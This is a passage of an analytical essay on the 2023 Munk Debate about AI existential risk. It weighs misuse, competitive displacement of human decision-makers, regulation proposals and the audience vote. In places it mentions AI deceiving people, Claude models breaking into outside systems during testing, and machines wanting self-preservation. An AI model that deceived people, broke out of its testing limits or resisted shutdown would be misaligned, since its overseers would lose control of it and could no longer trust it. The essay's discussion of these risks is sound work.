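LeCun's hate speech example supports his argument only where partial success is enough. A filter that catches 99 percent of hate speech is doing well, but stopping 99 percent of engineered pandemics would still leave some that could be catastrophic. If defences stop 99.9 percent of attempts to cause a global catastrophe, the chance that at least one of 1,000 serious attempts gets through is about 63 percent. A majority with better AI can still lose if defence is harder than attack or takes longer, as it does when a virus spreads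 faster than people can make a vaccine. LeCun's reply also assumes that the defenders can trust their own AI, which they could not do if its goals were misaligned.

Mitchell called malicious use the only plausible scenario in the case, but she doubted that AI would give people a uniquely powerful new way to destroy humanity. On stage, according to Video Highlight, she said that information about making weapons was already online and that an attack would have to get through many layers of institutions and technology. She told Griffiths that complex societies are fragile but also resilient. Tegmark answered that AI would speed up research itself. He said that a system could do a year's research in nine hours and that, if asked for a biological weapon to kill everyone, it could find a way much sooner than people would.

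Evidence from 2026 partly supports both sides. In *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, Hong and colleagues report a randomised trial with 153 novices in a real laboratory. Help from AI models made no significant difference to whether they completed a core set of tasks. This supports Mitchell's point that getting information is only part of the work, but the trial did not test trained biologists or the stronger models released since. In September 2026, Anthropic treated its new model as having reached the lower of the company's two risk thresholds for chemical and biological weapons, the one for weapons that are not novel, according to *System Card: Claude Opus 5.5*. Such a weapon could kill a great many people without coming close to ending humanity, so the decision supports Bengio's worry about misuse more than it supports the motion.

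### Displacement by competition

Tegmark's third route was competition, which he called the most obvious one and "remarkably little discussed". It could lead to catastrophe even if AI obeyed people and no one used it to kill. He told Griffiths that superhuman AI would by definition do every job better than people, so companies that kept human workers would lose to those that replaced them. Companies with human chief executives would lose in the same way, then armies with human generals, and finally countries with human governments. He thought this was already beginning, as people delegated more and more decisions to machines.

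Each choice could be sensible for the people making it. Suppose two rival companies earn 10 each while people run both. If one hands its decisions to AI, it earns 12 and its rival earns 4, but if both do so, each earns 6. Each company does better by handing over its decisions, whatever the other does, but both end up earning less than when people ran them.

Competitive pressure varies along Tegmark's chain. Companies that fall behind can go bankrupt within a few years. Armies are really tested only in wartime, although slow human decisions would be a severe disadvantage in a fast-moving war. Countries seldom disappear because a neighbour is better governed, and voters and lawmakers can require human leaders. The last step, to AI governments, is therefore the weakest, unless a country's rivals use AI to become much richer or stronger. Bengio's essay describes a related pressure on the AI systems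 themselves. People copy the systems that perform best, and he expected this to favour more autonomous ones, including those better at deceiving people.

Mitchell did not believe that AI would become capable and autonomous enough for any of this in the near future. LeCun expected AI to stay docile and make people stronger, according to *Did Bengio and Tegmark lose a debate about AI x-risk*. His side pointed out that people had adapted to writing and calculators without losing their abilities, and doubted that companies using AI would always perform better. The historical examples support LeCun, but when machines took over physical work, people could move to mental work. The affirmative side replied that superhuman AI would be better than people at both.

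In November 2026 the industry was still divided over whether to hand decisions to AI. Axios, in *Scoop: AI leaders clash over surrendering human free will*, reported that some Anthropic employees think humanity will give decision-making power to superhuman AI, and in many cases should. Sam Altman of OpenAI and Alexandr Wang of Meta both said people should stay in charge. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, told Newsweek it was "absurd" to suggest he favoured surrendering human free will, and said AI should stay subject to democratic processes. Axios stood by its report.

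Amodei distinguished between an AI that governs society and one that completes a task, such as driving a car. Tegmark argues that competition can erode this distinction. Setting prices, choosing whom to hire and picking military targets are tasks, and a country could hand them over to AI one at a time without voting to let it govern.

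## The call for regulation, and how the audience and critics judged the case

Tegmark wanted governments to treat powerful AI systems like new medicines. He told Griffiths that a company has to persuade experts at the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA), or a similar agency elsewhere, that a drug is safe before selling it, while AI was a "total wild west". According to Video Highlight, his side called on stage for reversing the burden of proof, so that a company would have to show that a powerful system was safe instead of others having to show that it was dangerous.

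He had no faith in self-regulation. Drug companies had also asked for trust in the 1950s, he said, until their medicines killed so many people that policymakers created the FDA. His dates are wrong. Congress first required proof of safety in 1938, after a poisonous syrup killed about 100 people, and added proof of effectiveness in 1962, after thalidomide had caused severe birth defects in thousands of babies. The history still supports his distrust of companies, but both laws followed a disaster, so he was asking a lot of lawmakers in wanting them to act before one.

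Drug regulators also know what counts as evidence of safety. If 3,000 people take a drug and none die from it, we can be 95 percent confident that it kills fewer than about 1 in 1,000. Nobody can run such a trial on a system whose first serious failure might be irreversible. A month after the debate, Bengio (2023) told a US Senate subcommittee in *Written Testimony of Professor Yoshua Bengio* that no advanced AI system of the day was demonstrably safe against loss of control. Applied strictly, Tegmark's rule would therefore ban superhuman AI until somebody invented a convincing test.

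A check before release may also come too late. A new pill does no harm while it sits in a laboratory, but the Claude models that broke into outside systems in 2026 did so during testing.

According to Video Highlight, Bengio argued for regulation on stage by comparing AI companies with fossil fuel companies, which had hidden the damage they did because it was profitable. He said governments should step in where companies' aims differ from society's needs. The AI researcher David Krueger made the same point about incentives in a comment on von Wendt's post, arguing that safety from existential catastrophe is a common good, so companies will supply too little of it. For example, suppose extra safety work would cost a company $1 billion and prevent $10 billion of expected harm, of which only $500 million would fall on the company. The work is worth doing for society, but the company would lose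 $500 million by doing it.

LeCun told Griffiths that companies have no incentive to build dangerous machines, because people will not want them. That reasoning holds for turbojets, because their passengers bear the risk, but people often buy products that endanger others. Krueger also wrote that Facebook, LeCun's employer, had acknowledged failing to act to prevent its part in the genocide of the Rohingya and faced a $150 billion lawsuit over it.

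### From the pause letter to the Senate

*Pause Giant AI Experiments*, the Future of Life Institute's open letter of March 2023, called on all AI laboratories to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months. It called for the pause to be public and verifiable, and for governments to impose a moratorium if companies did not agree to one quickly. Laboratories and independent experts would use the time to write shared safety protocols. Kahn (2023) reported in Fortune that more than 1,100 people had signed, including Elon Musk and the heads of the AI companies Stability AI and Conjecture. Bengio also signed, according to Mila's *Yoshua Bengio joins hundreds of signatories in open letter*.

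The open letter asked for a narrower pause than many people assumed. The Future of Life Institute's *FAQs about FLI’s Open Letter Calling for a Pause* (2023) states that the pause did not cover all AI research or any system already on the market. But the letter did not include a way to verify a pause, and the ban on biological weapons shows why verification matters. Tegmark praised biologists to Griffiths for getting those weapons banned in the 1970s, yet the Soviet Union signed the treaty and then ran a huge secret weapons programme.

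The six-month pause was also very short by Bengio's own estimate. He told the Senate that human-level AI within five years would be especially worrying, because scientists and regulators would probably need much longer than that to prepare. The pause would have given them less than a tenth of the time he thought they needed, so it made sense only as a first step.

In the testimony, Bengio went into far more detail than he could on stage. He argued that an AI system can do major harm only under certain conditions, which he sorted into four groups, and that governments could act on each:

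- **Access:** who can use or alter a powerful system. He proposed licences for companies and people, as for airline pilots, and limits on sharing the code and trained models of the most capable systems.
- **Misalignment:** whether the system acts as its operators intend and within society's norms. He wanted independent audits and a ban on powerful systems that are "not convincingly safe".
- **Raw intellectual power:** how well the system understands the world and makes plans. Developers would have to register any system trained with more than a set amount of computing power.
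- **Scope of actions:** what the system can affect. He wanted limits on what highly capable systems could do on the internet, and he wanted people to register for social media and email accounts in person, with identification, so that AI could not take over large numbers of them.

The scheme is useful because the groups can partly substitute for one another. If nobody can tell whether a system is misaligned, a regulator can still restrict who runs it or disconnect it from the internet.

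Bengio wanted more scrutiny of AI than governments apply to medicines, transport or nuclear power, with criminal penalties for developing dangerous systems. Because software crosses borders easily, he called for a treaty and a United Nations agency like the one that inspects nuclear sites. He also wanted trade barriers against countries that ignored the standards. He asked for research spending on the scale of the space programme, some of which would pay for secure laboratories in several countries to develop defences against rogue AI. The laboratories would probably need powerful AI themselves, and to keep them from starting an arms race, he wanted independent non-profit bodies to run them under international oversight.

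Bengio later revised the testimony as an essay, *Government Interventions to Avert Future Catastrophic AI Risks*. In October 2023 he, Geoffrey Hinton and more than twenty others published *Managing AI Risks in an Era of Rapid Progress*, which called for large technology companies and public funders to spend at least a third of their AI research budgets on safety and ethical use.

Some of the testimony's most specific proposals have fared poorly. Bengio wanted strict rules or bans on highly advanced systems trained by methods that might give them goals of their own, such as reinforcement learning. Developers have since made that method a standard part of training their best models, which they sell as agents that act online. He also cited Canada's proposed Artificial Intelligence and Data Act as an example to follow, because it set broad aims in law and left the details to regulations that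 officials could update quickly, but the bill lapsed in January 2025.

### Present harms and open models

According to Video Highlight, Mitchell argued in both her opening and closing speeches that talk of extinction distracts people from harms AI already causes, such as bias and disinformation. She told Griffiths that she was very optimistic about governments' efforts to regulate AI, though she noted that companies asked for rules and sometimes lobbied against them. She also thought it was "great marketing" for a company to say its AI could destroy humanity.

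On stage she compared restricting AI because of unfounded speculation to restricting vaccines for the same reason. The comparison partly supports Tegmark's case, since regulators approve vaccines only after the kind of safety testing he wanted for AI.

The defender of the motion who had imagined the alien fleet replied that, by Mitchell's logic, climate change is a distraction from obesity. He also thought her objection assumed its conclusion. He argued that if AI has a 10 percent chance of causing human extinction within fifty years, people should think about it even if other problems get less attention, and that if the chance is tiny, they should not bother. He is right that the objection cannot show that the motion is false. But lawmakers have limited time, so it still matters whether measures against future catastrophe also help people AI is harming now.

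Bengio's proposals would partly address the harms AI already causes. He told the Senate that misalignment was already causing harm, for instance when a company unintentionally built a vision system that was much worse at recognising Black people's faces. The audits he wanted could catch such faults, and he also wanted labels on AI-generated content. Tegmark's institute took a similar position on the day Bengio testified. In *US Senate Hearing ‘Oversight of AI’*, Aguirre (2023) urged Congress to regulate at once and listed discrimination and disinformation alongside existential risk. The pause letter is more vulnerable to Mitchell's objection, because a halt to training larger models would not change a biased loan algorithm that a bank already uses.

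LeCun proposed openness instead. According to Video Highlight, he said future AI systems should be like Wikipedia, with millions of people contributing to and checking them, and he expected this to bring a new age of enlightenment. Openness also prevents a few companies from controlling a technology that everyone depends on. Bengio took that danger seriously, and in his testimony he proposed that a substantial share of the organisations licensed to hold advanced models should have to work for the public good.

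The affirmative side replied that somebody would misuse a powerful open system once it was available. Wikipedia is a poor comparison because an editor can undo vandalism in minutes, but nobody can recall a model after thousands of people have copied it. Readers can also check an encyclopedia article by reading it, but they cannot check a model by reading the trillion numbers in it. This reply applies only to models capable of great harm, and Bengio limited his proposal to those above "a critical threshold of competency". He didn't say where the threshold was, so LeCun could have accepted the principle and still published every model that existed in 2023.

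### What became of the demands

The pause letter made governments take AI more seriously, according to Longterm Wiki's *Pause Giant AI Experiments*, but companies kept accelerating and invested vast sums in infrastructure. In October 2025 the *Statement on Superintelligence*, which Tegmark's institute issued and Bengio signed, asked for much more than the letter's six-month pause. It called for a ban with no fixed end date, though only on developing superhuman AI, until there was broad scientific agreement that this could be done safely and strong public support.

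The United States has moved some way towards reviewing AI models before release. In June 2026 an executive order called for a voluntary framework that would give the government access to the most capable models up to 30 days before release, but disclaimed any licensing requirement. That month the Commerce Department used export controls to make Anthropic withdraw its two most advanced models, which returned on 1 July. OpenAI initially limited the release of GPT-5.6 at the government's request. Lawfare's *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System* (October 2026) called the result a licensing system in practice.

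The American arrangement for AI resembles Tegmark's proposal more in its timing than in its burden of proof, because officials can object to a model but its developer does not have to prove it safe. A drug company, by contrast, has to meet published standards, and the FDA usually takes six to ten months to review a drug after years of trials. The Information reported in November 2026 that the administration was refusing to release information about the framework, so outsiders cannot easily judge what the reviews involve.

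### The vote

Before the speeches, 67 percent of the audience supported the motion and 33 percent opposed it. Ninety-two percent said the debate might change their minds. The voting system failed at the end, so Griffiths asked for a show of hands, saw no clear winner and called the debate a draw for now, according to Video Highlight. Ticket buyers were to receive a ballot by email within 24 hours.

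The final result was 64 percent for and 36 percent against, though von Wendt's *Did Bengio and Tegmark lose a debate about AI x-risk* reported an early figure of 61 percent in support. The Munk Debates give victory to the side that gains support, so the opponents won. The organization records a swing of 3 points, while *The Munk Debate on AI R&D*, a post on the blog Global Nerdy whose writer was hostile to Tegmark's links with the effective altruism movement, gives the opponents a gain of 4. Rounding can explain the difference. For example, a fall from 67.4 to 63.6 percent is 3.8 points, which rounds to 4, but the rounded percentages, 67 and 64, are 3 points apart.

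A shift this small supports almost no conclusions. Nobody has said how many people returned the email ballot. If 500 did and were a random sample of the audience, the margin of error would be about 4 points either way, which is more than the shift. The sample probably wasn't random, either. If 35 percent of the supporters and 40 percent of the opponents replied, the emailed vote would have been 64 percent for the motion, the actual result, even if nobody had changed sides.

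The three-point drop in support is a net change, so more people may have changed their minds than the "only 3 percent" of the audience that Munk Debates (2023) announced. In an audience of 100, for example, support would also have fallen from 67 to 64 if 13 supporters had turned against the motion and 10 opponents had switched to supporting it.

One reader of von Wendt's post suggested that people with no firm opinion who hear four clever speakers disagree will drift towards 50–50, whatever the arguments. That would hurt whichever side started ahead. The vote suggests that most of the audience ignored Tegmark's very low standard of proof, since more than a third voted against a motion that he read as requiring only a risk above zero. It gives no sign that Bengio and Tegmark won over many of the people who had said they were open to persuasion.

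### What the critics thought

Some of the sharpest criticism came from people who agreed with the motion. The writer who had imagined the alien fleet complained that all four debaters and the moderator kept shifting from whether the risk exists to how soon it might arrive and what governments should do about it. His own views show that these questions are separate, since he put the chance of AI causing human extinction within fifty years above 10 percent but was weakly against banning large training runs. He compared this to thinking alcoholism is a serious problem without wanting Prohibition back. Mixing these questions also makes the vote harder to interpret, because someone who feared extinction but disliked the pause letter might have voted against the motion.

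Von Wendt, who admitted a strong bias towards the motion, thought Bengio and Tegmark had much better arguments but presented them less persuasively. In *Did Bengio and Tegmark lose a debate about AI x-risk*, he suggested that their near-identical views were a handicap, because Mitchell's dismissal of the whole idea made LeCun look like the moderate on stage, and undecided listeners may have sided with LeCun. The opponents also relied on familiar rules of thumb, such as the idea that people have always feared new technology, while the case for the motion took more explaining. Von Wendt called this explanation highly speculative. One weakness is that the opponents' disagreement also gave the affirmative side an opening. LeCun expected human-level AI and Mitchell did not, so Bengio and Tegmark could have asked LeCun to answer his own partner.

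Other readers were less sure that the arguments were better. One, who mostly agreed with the opponents, accused Tegmark of attacking straw men, appealing to authority and reversing the burden of proof, but found Bengio somewhat more persuasive. A self-described sceptic of AI doom also thought Bengio was the best of the four debaters, because he stayed calm, admitted uncertainty and concentrated on malicious use. This sceptic found Tegmark's repeated requests for probabilities irritating and barely an argument. The requests had a purpose, since Mitchell could hardly call the risk negligible without having some range in mind, but asking for her estimate did not justify Tegmark's own.

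A supporter of the motion wanted concrete scenarios showing step by step how AI could cause a catastrophe, and thought Bengio and Tegmark had presented the argument vaguely. Each added detail makes a scenario easier to picture but less likely to happen exactly as described, and an opponent can attack the detail and seem to have refuted the risk. Still, listeners new to the argument need at least one worked example, and Tegmark covered three routes to catastrophe in six minutes.

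Tim Scarfe and David Foster gave the harshest verdict, on the machine-learning podcast MLST. They strongly agreed with Mitchell, though they thought LeCun had been too general. According to the episode's description, they rejected Tegmark's claim about AI's "blast radius" because he gave no credible mechanism for extinction. They also saw no evidence for Bengio's view that machines would come to want to preserve themselves.

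Scarfe and Foster were right that the affirmative side offered little evidence for the later steps of its argument. But they faulted the speakers for not showing that "today's AI" poses an existential threat, which neither Bengio nor Tegmark had set out to show. Bengio had told Griffiths that he did not think GPT-4 was dangerous by itself. The motion was about AI research and development, and so about what researchers might build next. Scarfe and Foster wanted claims about existential threats to meet a high standard of evidence before anyone restricted research. Bengio's case for starting early was meant to answer that demand.
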